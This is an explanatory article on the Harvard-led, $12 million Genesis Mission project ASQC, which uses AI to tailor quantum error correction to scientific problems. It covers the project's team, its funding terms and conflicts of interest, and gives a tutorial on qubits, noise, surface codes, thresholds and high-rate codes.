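# The Harvard-led Genesis Mission project to improve quantum computing with AI

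## The award and the quantum computing terms behind it

The US Department of Energy is giving $12 million to Application-Aware Error Correction Codesign for Scientific Quantum Computing (ASQC), a research project led by Harvard physicist Mikhail Lukin. Today's quantum computers make errors too often to finish most of the calculations scientists want to run. The ASQC researchers plan to use artificial intelligence to tailor error correction to particular scientific problems, then test the results on working machines.

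The Genesis Mission, a federal programme for speeding up science with AI, funds ASQC. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 8 October 2026, lists ASQC among 12 Phase II awards, the larger kind of Genesis Mission grant. ("Super Intelligence" is the federal government's current name for AI in general, not a claim about how capable the systems are.) The 12 awards total $159 million. Graham (2026) reported them the same day in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

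Harvard's article, *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (Sweet, 2026), dates the announcement to 9 October, a day later than the department's own page. The article came out on 20 November, and a press release from QuEra (2026), a quantum computing company on the team, followed on 23 November. That is why the award often carries a November date, although the department had announced it six weeks earlier. Harvard's article puts ASQC's award at $12 million, close to the $13.25 million average for the 12 awards. The department writes "Error Correcting" in the project's name, while Harvard writes "Error Correction".

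### The team

Lukin, who co-directs the Harvard Quantum Initiative, is the principal investigator, the scientist responsible for the project. Two other Harvard physicists, Markus Greiner and Susanne Yelin, work with him. The outside partners are MIT and Cornell; the Los Alamos, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia national laboratories; and the companies QuEra, NVIDIA and Anthropic. Lukin told Sweet that universities often collaborate on quantum computing but less often work with national laboratories and major companies.

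Harvard, MIT and QuEra will provide the hardware for the experimental tests. QuEra builds neutral-atom quantum computers, in which each qubit is a single uncharged atom held in place by laser light. Lukin and Greiner co-founded the company, and Lukin is a chief scientist there. The three institutions have long worked together. *A potential quantum leap*, an article from Harvard's technology-transfer office, describes an error-correction experiment that Lukin and Greiner led jointly with Vladan Vuletić of MIT, in collaboration with QuEra.

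Sweet lists the other six partners without saying what each will do. Their earlier work suggests why some of them were included, but it does not establish their roles under this award.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, has the most direct link. Its *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) presents work that Andi Gu led, with the Anthropic physicist Alek Kemeny as mentor and Yelin and Lukin as collaborators. The company published it on 16 October, eight days after the department's announcement. The paper's people and subject overlap with ASQC's, so circuit design is a reasonable guess at Anthropic's share.

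NVIDIA, which makes the processors that much of AI runs on, is an investor in QuEra. According to The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Unveils Gigaquop-Class Fault-Tolerant Roadmap*, the two companies are already connecting QuEra's machines to NVIDIA hardware so that error correction can keep pace with a running computation. NVIDIA could plausibly do similar work within ASQC.

The national laboratories bring more specific experience. Sandia researchers developed what GovCIO Media's *DOE Looks to AI to Advance Next Generation of Quantum* describes as the first practical way to detect atom loss in a neutral-atom machine. Atoms sometimes escape from the laser light and the information they held is lost, so knowing which atom has gone helps researchers repair the damage. Lawrence Berkeley leads one of five quantum research centres that the department set up in an earlier round of funding worth $625 million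 over five years. Harvard Chemistry's *Harvard partners with national labs on quantum computing* reported that Harvard researchers would have important roles in it. Sweet lists Cornell and Los Alamos by name only.

### What the project will do

ASQC has three tasks, and each depends on the one before.

The team will first train AI models to learn which errors matter for a given problem. When a scientist wants one number from a quantum computer, such as the energy of a molecule, only some of the errors in the calculation will make that number wrong. Sweet says the problems will come from quantum simulation, materials science, chemistry and nuclear science.

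With that knowledge, the team will use AI to design codes and decoders to suit each problem. A code is a rule for spreading information over many qubits so that damage to a few of them does not destroy it. A decoder is a non-quantum program that uses a series of checks to work out which errors have probably occurred. Together they form a quantum error correction system.

The last task is to run the designs on the machines at Harvard, MIT and QuEra. A design that works well in simulation may depend on wrong assumptions about how errors occur in the atoms, and running it on a real machine will reveal that.

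"Codesign" in the project's title means making these choices together. QuEra's *What does it mean to co-design physical and QEC architectures?* defines it as choosing the code, the logical operations and the hardware implementation jointly, starting from the structure of the application. The older practice is to improve each layer separately.

The project builds on an experiment, published in 2025, in which Lukin and his collaborators lowered the error rate enough that adding qubits to the error correction made the machine more reliable. Above a certain error rate, adding qubits makes the machine less reliable, because each one is another thing that can go wrong. Lukin describes the aim of the new project as "scientific foundations for useful fault-tolerant quantum computers". A fault-tolerant computer is built so that a few faults during a computation do not spread into a wrong result. Laying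 the foundations is a more modest goal than building a finished machine, and $12 million is better suited to it.

### Qubits, gates and circuits

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits. Anthropic gives single atoms, superconducting circuits and particles of light as examples. In an atom, two internal states represent 0 and 1.

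A qubit can also be in a combination of the two, which physicists call a superposition and write as

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

The numbers a and b are amplitudes. They can be negative (in general they are complex numbers), and their squared magnitudes add up to 1. Measuring the qubit yields an ordinary bit, which is 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Measurement also ends the superposition, so a second measurement repeats the first result.

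OLCF, the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, compares this wider range of values to a finely graded dial, as opposed to an on-off switch. The comparison fits the amplitudes, which can vary continuously. It doesn't fit the readout, because measuring a qubit once gives a single bit and not the position of the dial.

It would be natural to conclude that a superposition is just a coin toss whose result nobody has seen yet. A small example shows why it is not. A gate is an elementary operation on one or a few qubits, and a common one, the Hadamard gate, acts as follows:

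|0⟩ becomes (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2

|1⟩ becomes (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

Applying the gate once to a qubit in state 0 makes a measurement equally likely to give 0 or 1, like a coin toss. Applying it again before measuring removes the randomness, which a second coin toss would not do. The two contributions to |1⟩ have opposite signs and cancel, so the result is always 0. Physicists call this cancellation interference, and quantum algorithms depend on it. The programmer arranges the gates so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up.

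Entanglement comes in with the second qubit. Two qubits have four possible readings (00, 01, 10 and 11), and their joint state has an amplitude for each. Take the state

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

When measured separately, each qubit gives 0 or 1 at random, but the two results always agree. This cannot happen if each qubit has its own independent state. If the first were in state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and the second in state c|0⟩ + d|1⟩, the amplitudes for 00, 01, 10 and 11 would be ac, ad, bc and bd. Since 01 never occurs, ad must be zero, so either a or d is zero. But then either ac or bd is also zero, so either 00 or 11 could never occur, although each should occur half the time. Qubits are entangled when their joint state cannot be described as a separate state for each qubit.

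This is also why quantum states are hard for ordinary computers to handle. A general state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, which is about a quadrillion for 50 qubits and doubles with each additional qubit. The electrons in a molecule or a solid are entangled in the same way, so calculations about them can exceed the capacity of any conventional computer, whereas a quantum computer can hold such a state directly in its qubits. Readout is again a limitation, because measuring 50 qubits yields 50 bits, not a quadrillion amplitudes, and those bits can give a useful answer only for problems with the right structure.

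A circuit is an ordered list of gates, usually with measurements at the end. A circuit of two gates produces the entangled pair above. Both qubits start in state 0, a Hadamard gate acts on the first, and a controlled-NOT gate then flips the second qubit if the first is 1. Useful circuits are much longer, which makes noise a serious problem.

### Noise, and the two meanings of "qubit"

Noise is anything that disturbs a qubit other than the intended gates, such as a stray magnetic field, a laser pulse that is slightly too strong or too long, or an atom that escapes. Some of the resulting errors have a counterpart in ordinary computing, such as a 0 turning into a 1. Others have none, such as a phase flip, which changes the sign between the two parts of a superposition, so that (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 becomes (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

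Whether a phase flip does harm depends on what the circuit does next. If the circuit measures the qubit straight away, the flip does no harm, because both states give 0 and 1 with equal probability. But if it applies a second Hadamard gate first, as in the earlier example, the result changes from always 0 to always 1. ASQC's first task is to distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones in circuits far too large to work through by hand.

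The simplest estimate of the damage ignores this distinction and asks how often a circuit runs with no error whatever. If each gate fails with probability p, independently of the others, a circuit of N gates runs cleanly with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ

At an error rate of one per 1,000 gates (p = 0.001), a circuit of 1,000 gates runs without error about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A circuit of 10,000 gates does so about 0.005% of the time, or roughly once in 22,000 runs. The table gives this probability for other cases.

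| Errors per gate | 1,000 gates | 10,000 gates | 1,000,000 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | practically never |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

The chance of a run without errors is about 37% whenever the number of gates equals one divided by the error rate. As a rule of thumb, that is about the longest circuit a machine can run. Making the hardware ten times more accurate allows circuits ten times longer, which helps but is still well short of what large applications need. The "gigaquop" in the title of QuEra's roadmap stands for a billion quantum operations, and by this rule a machine of that class would need an error rate of about one in a billion.

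Repeating the calculation does not help, because only one run in 22,000 is free of errors and there is usually no way to tell which one. A few problems are exceptions, such as factoring a large number, where anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. There is no such quick test for the energy of a molecule.

The estimate is rough. It is too pessimistic because it treats every error as fatal, and the phase flip shows that some are not. It also leaves out errors that occur while qubits wait between gates, which makes it too optimistic. Neither correction changes the conclusion for circuits of a million gates.

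Error correction addresses this problem by storing information in logical qubits instead of individual physical qubits. A physical qubit is one piece of hardware, which in ASQC's case is one atom. A logical qubit is one unit of quantum information, protected by a code that spreads it over many physical qubits. Ordinary computers protect a bit by copying it, but an unknown quantum state can't be copied, so the code entangles the physical qubits and stores the information in the group as a whole. The programmer writes the circuit for logical qubits. If these fail once in a million gates while the atoms still fail once in 1,000, a circuit of 10,000 gates runs without an error 99% of the time instead of almost never.

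Error correction requires extra atoms, which serve as the physical qubits. Anthropic says today's quantum computers have hundreds to thousands of physical qubits. If a code used, say, 100 physical qubits for each logical one, a machine with 3,000 atoms would have 30 logical qubits. The same machine would have 60 if a code designed for one particular problem could give the same protection with 50 physical qubits per logical qubit.

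## How the Genesis Mission chooses and pays for projects

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Secretary of Energy runs the programme, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies that take part.

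The programme's best-known goal is to double "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering" within a decade, which would take steady growth of about 7% a year. The goal comes from a statement the Department of Energy (2025) issued on the same day as the order, not from the order itself. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the programme, repeated the goal in June 2026, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

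The order requires the department to build a shared platform where researchers can use the national laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing, federal datasets, and AI models trained for particular scientific fields. The platform will also offer tools for running experiments automatically and AI agents that can explore possible designs and automate parts of the research.

The Department of Energy's call for applications, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), asks every funded team to use the platform when practical and to store its data and models there for other authorised researchers. ASQC would probably use the platform mostly for computing power, because simulating errors and training AI models both take a lot of it. The order's list of resources does not include quantum computers, which ASQC will get from Harvard, MIT and QuEra.

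### The quantum topics in the call

The Department of Energy opened the competition on 17 March 2026 with a budget of $293.76 million, which its announcement, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026), rounds down to $293 million. The call has 21 topics. Seventeen are national science and technology challenges, such as fusion energy and critical materials, and the other four are needs of the platform itself. Each topic contains several narrower focus areas, and every team had to pick one as its main subject.

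Two of the challenges concern quantum computing. "Discovering Quantum Algorithms with AI" is mostly about what to run on a quantum computer. Its focus areas include software tools for fault-tolerant machines, methods that combine quantum and ordinary computers, and problems in plasma and nuclear physics. "Realizing Quantum Systems for Discovery" is mostly about devices, including quantum computers, sensors and networks, though one focus area also covers error-correcting codes.

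ASQC closely matches "Application-aware Error Correction", the first focus area under quantum algorithms. The Department of Energy asked applicants in this area to use AI to find efficient error correction for specific scientific applications, and to design algorithms and hardware together to correct "the errors that significantly impact the final scientific result". The Harvard team very probably applied in this area. If so, the department decided it wanted this kind of research before it chose who would do it.

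The programme includes other quantum projects besides ASQC. A Virginia Tech-led team is using AI to design error-correcting codes, according to RQS, a research institute for quantum simulation. Fermilab, a national laboratory for particle physics, announced its own quantum award on the same day as ASQC's (Fermilab, 2026).

### Phase I and Phase II

The department offers two sizes of award. Phase I pays a small team to find out whether AI gives a real advantage in a piece of research, and Phase II pays a larger team to pursue an approach that already looks promising.

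| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 months | 3 years |
| Size | $500,000 to $750,000 | $6 million to $15 million |
| Required partners | At least two of: a national laboratory or user facility; a company; a university or non-profit | At least one national laboratory or user facility and at least one company |
| Review | Decision after 6 months on whether the team can go on to Phase II | Depends on the team's agreement with the department |

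The Phase II range comes from a calculation in the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). The department planned for Phase II teams to spend at three to five times the Phase I rate. A Phase I team with $500,000 for nine months spends about $667,000 a year, and three times that for three years is $6 million. A team with $750,000 for nine months spends $1 million a year, and five times that for three years is $15 million. The official grants listing, also titled *The Genesis Mission* (2026), gives a slightly higher maximum of $16 million.

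ASQC's $12 million comes to $4 million a year, which is in the upper half of the advertised range. But its total is about 9% below the $13.25 million average of the 12 awards in October.

Most Phase II teams will eventually come from Phase I, though the department expects only a small fraction of Phase I teams to advance. A team that believed it had already met the Phase I goals could apply directly for Phase II. ASQC must have done this, since the first Phase I teams had not reached their six-month review when the department announced ASQC's award.

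Reviewers judged applications on four main criteria, in descending order of importance: scientific merit and likely impact, the soundness of the methods, the quality of the team and its resources, and the budget. Commercial potential counted only for applied technology projects. Besides the reviewers' scores, the Department of Energy official who made the final choice could consider the balance between research fields and whether a project would strengthen ties between national laboratories, universities and companies.

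### How the numbers add up

The department chose 278 projects in July 2026. MIT, one of ASQC's partners, takes part in 15 of the Phase I projects, according to MIT News' *MIT projects selected for funding under US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission* (2026). In October the department added 12 Phase II awards, worth a total of $159 million, and six more Phase I awards. The other Phase II projects include simulating a fusion device, designing enzymes, mapping underground heat and building microchips for extreme conditions.

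The Department of Energy counts 297 projects in the programme's first year, but the three groups add up to 296 (278 + 12 + 6). A late addition to the July list would explain the difference, but that is a guess.

The awards appear to total more than the $293.76 million in the call. If all 278 projects in July were Phase I awards, October's six bring the number of Phase I awards to 284. At the advertised sizes, these would cost between $142 million and $213 million. Adding the $159 million for Phase II gives a total of $301 million to $372 million. If some of the July awards were larger, the total would be higher.

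The department is probably not paying for all three years of Phase II now. One year of the 12 awards costs about $53 million. Counting only that year brings the total down to between $195 million and $266 million, which fits the budget.

By the same figures, Phase II awards like ASQC's make up only 4% of the first-year total but will account for roughly half of the money over their three years.

### Whether the $12 million is guaranteed

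The Department of Energy's general terms suggest that it is not. The $293.76 million comes from the 2026 fiscal year and earlier ones. The department warned applicants that "future year funding depends on future congressional appropriations", the sums that Congress votes for each agency, normally once a year.

If ASQC follows this pattern, about $4 million is available for its first year, and the other $8 million depends on later votes in Congress. Sweet writes that the collaboration "has received $12 million", which is best understood as the planned total. Long research projects are often funded this way, and Congress usually funds their later years. But ASQC will have competition for the money, because Phase I teams can apply for Phase II until 17 December 2026, and the department plans a second round of both phases in the 2027 fiscal year.

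The department is using "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible federal contracts that avoid many of the usual rules for grants. Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes two versions. In one, the department pays a fixed price each time the team reaches an agreed milestone. In the other, it reimburses the team's costs, much as an ordinary research grant does. If a new code in a project like ASQC works in simulation but fails on the atoms, a team on the reimbursement version still gets its costs back, while a team on the milestone version may have to wait for its next payment.

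The department intends to sign one agreement with the lead institution of each team. For ASQC, that would be Harvard, which would then pass money on to most of its partners. The department pays the national laboratories directly, however.

Harvard's relations with the federal government add to the uncertainty. In May 2025 the Trump administration terminated research grants across the university, citing Harvard's delays in dealing with antisemitism. That September, district judge Allison Burroughs ordered the administration to restore the funding, which The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) puts at nearly $2.7 billion. She found that the cuts were illegal retaliation for Harvard's refusal to change its governance and policies, according to *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*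 (Casey and Thanawala, 2026). The First Circuit heard the administration's appeal on 5 October 2026, three days before the department announced ASQC's award. The government's lawyers focused on jurisdiction, arguing that only the Court of Federal Claims could decide the dispute, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* reported that the judges seemed sceptical, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. ASQC's grant is new and not among those in the case, but the ruling could affect where Harvard would have to sue if the government tried to cancel the award.

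### The companies' interests

Several ASQC participants have a stake in how well QuEra's technology does. Lukin, who leads the project, and Greiner, one of his two Harvard colleagues on it, co-founded QuEra. The project's three companies include QuEra itself and NVIDIA, which is an investor in QuEra.

The team still has good reasons to work with companies. Few organisations have neutral-atom quantum computers, and a team without access to one could only test its codes in simulation. Lukin told Sweet that the project needs this kind of collaboration because the team wants to make something nobody has made before. "We'll take all help," he said. The department also required every Phase II team to include at least one company, so the mix of universities, laboratories and companies that Lukin describes as uncommon is partly a result of the rules.

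The rules also limit how much federal money the companies can get. The Department of Energy envisaged that the companies on a team would together receive up to 20% of the requested budget. For ASQC that would be at most $2.4 million over three years, divided between QuEra, NVIDIA and Anthropic. A company must pay at least 20% of its own research costs, so if the three received the full $2.4 million, they would have to contribute at least $600,000. The minimum share rises to half for demonstration and commercial work. Partners can take part without federal money, as long as they contribute ideas to the research. QuEra calls itself a "collaborating partner", which does not make clear whether it is being paid.

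QuEra may benefit more from the results than from the direct payments. Suppose ASQC finds a code that halves the number of atoms needed for some chemistry problem but relies on something only neutral-atom machines do well. The finding could be sound and still help QuEra much more than its competitors, at public expense.

A subtler worry is that researchers with a financial interest in the outcome may unintentionally compare their designs with weak alternatives, which makes a new code look better than it would next to the best one available. Nothing suggests that the ASQC team has done so, and the project has barely started. If the team publishes its data and the details of its comparisons, outside researchers will be able to check them. Tests by people with no connection to QuEra would be stronger evidence, and the three national laboratories on the team might be able to run some.

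The Department of Energy chooses reviewers who have no conflicts of interest, and it can ask a winning team for information to resolve any concerns before signing an agreement. Its call also lists an interim conflict-of-interest policy among the conditions for awardees, but the call's administrative provisions may not apply to "other transaction" agreements, the kind the department is using. How far the policy binds ASQC therefore depends on the terms of ASQC's agreement.

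Other conditions affect who benefits from the research. Anything that embodies an invention from the project must be manufactured substantially in the United States unless the department grants a waiver, but a single company could still get most of the benefit. Teams are also expected to share their data and models on the platform, which does more to spread the benefit, although only authorised users have access and companies can protect proprietary data.

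### Criticism of the Genesis Mission

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, supports the programme but wants clearer goals. In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, it argues that Congress should require the programme to make its concrete goals clear, and then support it. The institute also wants the department to choose challenges with measurable outcomes and to be selective about which parts of the platform it builds itself.

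Judging whether the mission has met its goal of doubling research productivity requires deciding what to count. Papers are easy to count, but AI can increase their number without adding much to knowledge. Discoveries are closer to what people care about, but they are hard to count, and the value of some only becomes clear after decades. The description of what will double has also changed. The Department of Energy's launch statement used the phrase "science and engineering", while the programme's website, *Genesis Mission*, uses "research and innovation". These overlap, but they would lead to different measurements.

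Some of the department's procedures partly address the criticism. Each Phase I team must produce a quantitative assessment of whether its approach is on the way to a transformative result, and most of these teams will get no further money. The order, as published in the Federal Register, also requires the Secretary of Energy to report to the president every year on measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes. The first report was due by 24 November 2026. Gil defended the Phase II awards by saying that the teams "have already demonstrated what is possible" when they combine AI with scientific expertise, data and computing.

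These procedures work better for single projects than for the programme as a whole. A list of advances does not show how many would have happened without the Genesis Mission, or whether American research is on course to double its productivity. ASQC is easier to judge because its researchers can run one scientific problem with a standard code and with a code that AI has designed for that problem, then count the physical qubits each code needs to reach the same accuracy.

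## How quantum error correction works

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing it three times. If it stores a 0 as 000 and later finds 010, a majority vote restores the 0. This method does not work for qubits, because no device can copy an unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem.

Suppose a device copied plain 0s and 1s correctly, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so the device would turn a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into

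a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

Two true copies would look different:

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

The results match only if a or b is zero, in which case the qubit held an ordinary bit. Copies would not be enough anyway, because a majority vote requires measuring each qubit, which ends the superposition.

The failed copy, a|00⟩ + b|11⟩, is an entangled state whose amplitudes, a and b, belong to the pair of qubits and not to either one alone. Quantum error-correcting codes use states of this kind.

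### The three-qubit code

The simplest example is the three-qubit repetition code. Encoding starts with one qubit in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and two more in state 0. Two controlled-NOT gates, one from the first qubit to the second and one from the first to the third, flip both extra qubits whenever the first is 1. The result is one logical qubit:

a|000⟩ + b|111⟩

Suppose noise flips the second qubit, which gives a|010⟩ + b|101⟩. The machine has to find the flipped qubit without measuring any of the three individually, so it uses two parity checks, one comparing qubits 1 and 2 and the other comparing qubits 2 and 3.

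Each check uses an extra qubit, called an ancilla, that starts in state 0. A controlled-NOT gate from each of the two data qubits flips the ancilla if that qubit is 1, so the ancilla ends in 0 if the data qubits agree and in 1 if they differ. Here qubits 1 and 2 differ in both parts of the superposition (01 in one, 10 in the other), so measuring the ancilla always gives 1, without revealing or disturbing a and b.

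The two results together are the syndrome. *Rethinking Quantum Circuits* (2026) lists what each one means if at most one qubit has flipped:

| Error | Check on qubits 1 and 2 | Check on qubits 2 and 3 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | None |
| Qubit 1 flipped | 1 | 0 | Flip qubit 1 |
| Qubit 2 flipped | 1 | 1 | Flip qubit 2 |
| Qubit 3 flipped | 0 | 1 | Flip qubit 3 |

In the example both checks give 1, so the machine flips the second qubit and recovers a|000⟩ + b|111⟩.

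Real noise often turns a qubit slightly instead of flipping it completely. This leaves the qubit in a superposition of "no flip" and "flip", with most of the weight on "no flip". Measuring the checks forces it into one or the other. Usually both checks give 0 and the small disturbance is gone. Occasionally the result is a full flip, which the table shows how to repair. Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, point out that ordinary analog computers have no equivalent correction, and their small disturbances are hard to control.

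Two flips defeat the code. If qubits 1 and 2 both flip, the state becomes a|110⟩ + b|001⟩, and the syndrome is the same as for a flip of qubit 3. The decoder picks the likelier explanation and flips qubit 3, which leaves a|111⟩ + b|000⟩. The logical qubit has now flipped and every check is satisfied. If each qubit flips independently with probability p and the checks themselves are perfect, this kind of failure has probability

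3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.001 that is about three in a million, more than 300 times better than a single unprotected qubit.

### Phase errors

The same code makes logical phase errors more likely. A phase flip on any one of the three qubits changes the state to a|000⟩ − b|111⟩. The bits still agree, so both checks give 0 and the error goes undetected. Since any of the three qubits can cause it, a logical phase error is about three times as likely as on one unprotected qubit.

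A different form of the same code can correct a phase flip. A Hadamard gate on each qubit turns 0 into |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and 1 into |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, so the encoded state becomes a|+++⟩ + b|−−−⟩. A phase flip changes + into − and back, just as a bit flip changes 0 into 1 and back. Checks that compare signs can therefore locate a phase flip, but they can't detect bit flips.

In 1995 the mathematician Peter Shor combined the two forms. Shor's code spreads a qubit over three qubits to protect it from phase flips, then spreads each of those over three more to protect it from bit flips, for a total of nine. Checks inside each block of three locate a flipped bit, while checks between blocks identify a block with the wrong sign. The checks between blocks do not show which qubit caused the wrong sign, but a phase flip on any of the block's three qubits has the same effect, and the same correction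 fixes it. The code can correct any error on a single qubit, since every such error is a combination of a bit flip, a phase flip, both together and no error.

The distance of a code is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical information unnoticed. The three-qubit code has distance 1, because a single phase flip can do this, and Shor's code has distance 3. A code of distance d can correct (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, so a distance of 3 corrects one error, 5 corrects two and 7 corrects three. Researchers summarise a code as n, k, d, where n is the number of data qubits, k the number of logical qubits and d the distance, so Shor's code is 9, 1, 3.

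### The surface code

The best-known code for real machines is the surface code. Its data qubits form a square grid with d rows and d columns. Between them sit d² − 1 ancillas, each of which checks the four data qubits around it, or two at the edges. Half of the checks detect bit flips and half detect phase flips, in a chessboard pattern. The total is

d² + (d² − 1) = 2d² − 1

physical qubits for one logical qubit, or 17 at distance 3, 49 at distance 5 and 97 at distance 7. Every gate in a check joins two neighbours, which suits chips with fixed wiring.

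A bit flip in the middle of the grid changes the results of the two bit-flip checks next to it. A chain of flips changes only the checks at its two ends, because each check in between touches two flipped qubits whose effects cancel. The decoder has to guess the chain from its ends. If the real errors and the attempted repair together form a line from one side of the grid to the opposite side, the logical qubit has changed. The shortest such line has d qubits, so the code has distance d.

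The checks can also fail, and a single wrong measurement looks just like an error in the data. The machine therefore repeats the checks, and the decoder compares successive rounds. A data error changes a check's result from then on, whereas a faulty measurement usually changes it for only one round. According to the physicist John Preskill's slides, *Quantum error correction gets real* (2026), a grid of size d needs a number of rounds proportional to d. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google Quantum AI reported a superconducting processor that completed a round every 1.1 microseconds.

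### The threshold and the suppression factor

A larger grid makes the logical qubit more reliable only if the physical qubits are good enough. For the surface code the approximate rule is

ε_d ≈ A × (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

- ε_d is the logical error rate at distance d, here counted per round of checks.
- p is the physical error rate, the chance that one operation on the hardware fails.
- p_th is the threshold, the physical error rate below which a larger code is a better one.
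- d is the code distance, an odd number in this formula.
- A is a constant that depends on the machine and the decoder but not on d.

The exponent is the smallest number of errors that can make the decoder choose the wrong correction. At distance 5, errors on three of the five qubits in a line across the grid produce the same syndrome as errors on the other two. Two errors are more likely than three, so the decoder applies corrections to the two qubits that had no errors, which completes the line. Three is (5 + 1)/2, and the probability of three independent errors is proportional to p³.

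The suppression factor, written Λ, is how many times the logical error rate falls when the distance rises by two. Dividing the formula for d by the formula for d + 2 cancels A and leaves one power of the ratio:

Λ = ε_d / ε_(d+2) = (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2 − (d + 3)/2) = p_th / p

If the threshold is 1%, hardware with a physical error rate of 0.1% has Λ = 10, and hardware at 0.5% has Λ = 2. At 2%, Λ = 0.5, so each increase in distance doubles the logical error rate. The threshold varies with the code, the decoder and the kind of noise. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (Spencer, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold of roughly 0.1% to 1% for the surface code and physical error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% for current devices.

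Google Quantum AI measured Λ = 2.14 on codes of distance 3, 5 and 7, with a logical error rate of 0.143% per round at distance 7. A team at the University of Science and Technology of China later measured Λ = 1.40 on its own superconducting processor, according to Quantum Computing Report. The neutral-atom experiment that ASQC builds on also got below the threshold.

### What a low error rate costs

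Troyer and colleagues estimate that useful applications begin at around 100 logical qubits with error rates of about 1 in 10 billion. Large chemistry calculations and codebreaking need more than 1,000 logical qubits and error rates of 1 in a quadrillion or better. For comparison, Quantinuum's Helios processor recently set a record with a failure rate of 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000 (Hughes, 2026, *'A new record in quantum error correction'*).

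Suppose a machine has a logical error rate of 1 in 100 at distance 5 and needs to reach 1 in 10 billion. The rate has to fall by a factor of 100 million. If Λ is 10, this takes eight steps, since 10⁸ is 100 million. Each step adds two to the distance, so the code needs distance 5 + 16 = 21 and 2 × 21² − 1 = 881 physical qubits per logical qubit. If Λ is 2, the machine needs 27 steps, because 2²⁶ is only about 67 million. The distance is then 59, and each logical qubit needs 6,961 physical qubits.

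The table repeats the calculation for other values, including the two measured ones.

| Suppression factor | Distance needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits for 100 logical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 (China) | 115 | 26,449 | 2.6 million |
| 2 | 59 | 6,961 | 696,100 |
| 2.14 (Google) | 55 | 6,049 | 604,900 |
| 4 | 33 | 2,177 | 217,700 |
| 10 | 21 | 881 | 88,100 |

Every machine in the table is below the threshold, but the one in the top row needs 30 times as many qubits as the one in the bottom row. Halving the physical error rate, which doubles Λ from 2 to 4, reduces the number of qubits needed by more than two thirds.

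The table understates the value of better hardware because it assumes that every machine has the same logical error rate at distance 5. By the rule, raising Λ from 2 to 10 also divides that rate by 5³, or 125. The Λ = 10 machine would then reach the target at distance 17, with 577 physical qubits.

A less demanding error target also reduces the number of physical qubits needed. If a scientific problem could tolerate one logical error in 100 million, the machine with Λ = 2 would need distance 45 and 4,049 physical qubits, 42% fewer than under the stricter target. ASQC is looking for reductions of this general kind.

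The rule works best when errors are independent, but errors on real hardware are not entirely independent. When Google Quantum AI added errors on purpose, the exponent was about 80% of its ideal value. The team also ran repetition codes up to distance 29, which protect against only one kind of error and so reach low error rates with few qubits. The logical error rate stopped falling at about 1 in 10 billion, the target in the example. About once an hour, a burst of errors struck some 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and the team did not know why. High-energy impacts had caused a similar floor, at 1 in a million, on an earlier Google processor, and the team credits a change in the chip's design with removing it. The newer floor may also have an engineering solution, but making the code a little larger will not remove it.

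### High-rate codes

The surface code gives each logical qubit its own grid. A high-rate code stores many logical qubits in one block, so the same checks help protect all of them. The encoding rate, k/n, is the number of logical qubits (k) divided by the number of data qubits (n).

Bravyi, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory*, described an IBM code that stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits and uses another 144 qubits to check for errors. They estimated that the surface code would need nearly 3,000 physical qubits to protect 12 logical qubits equally well. Their simulations suggest that, at a physical error rate of 0.1%, the logical qubits could be preserved for nearly a million rounds of error checks. The code's error threshold is about 0.8%, close to that of the surface code.

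IBM's code is a quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, which means that each check involves only a few qubits and each qubit takes part in only a few checks. These limits matter because every gate in a check can introduce an error. The surface code is also an LDPC code, but its checks connect only neighbouring qubits, while high-rate codes also need connections between distant ones. In IBM's design, each qubit connects to six others, some of them far away, and the chip would need two layers of wiring.

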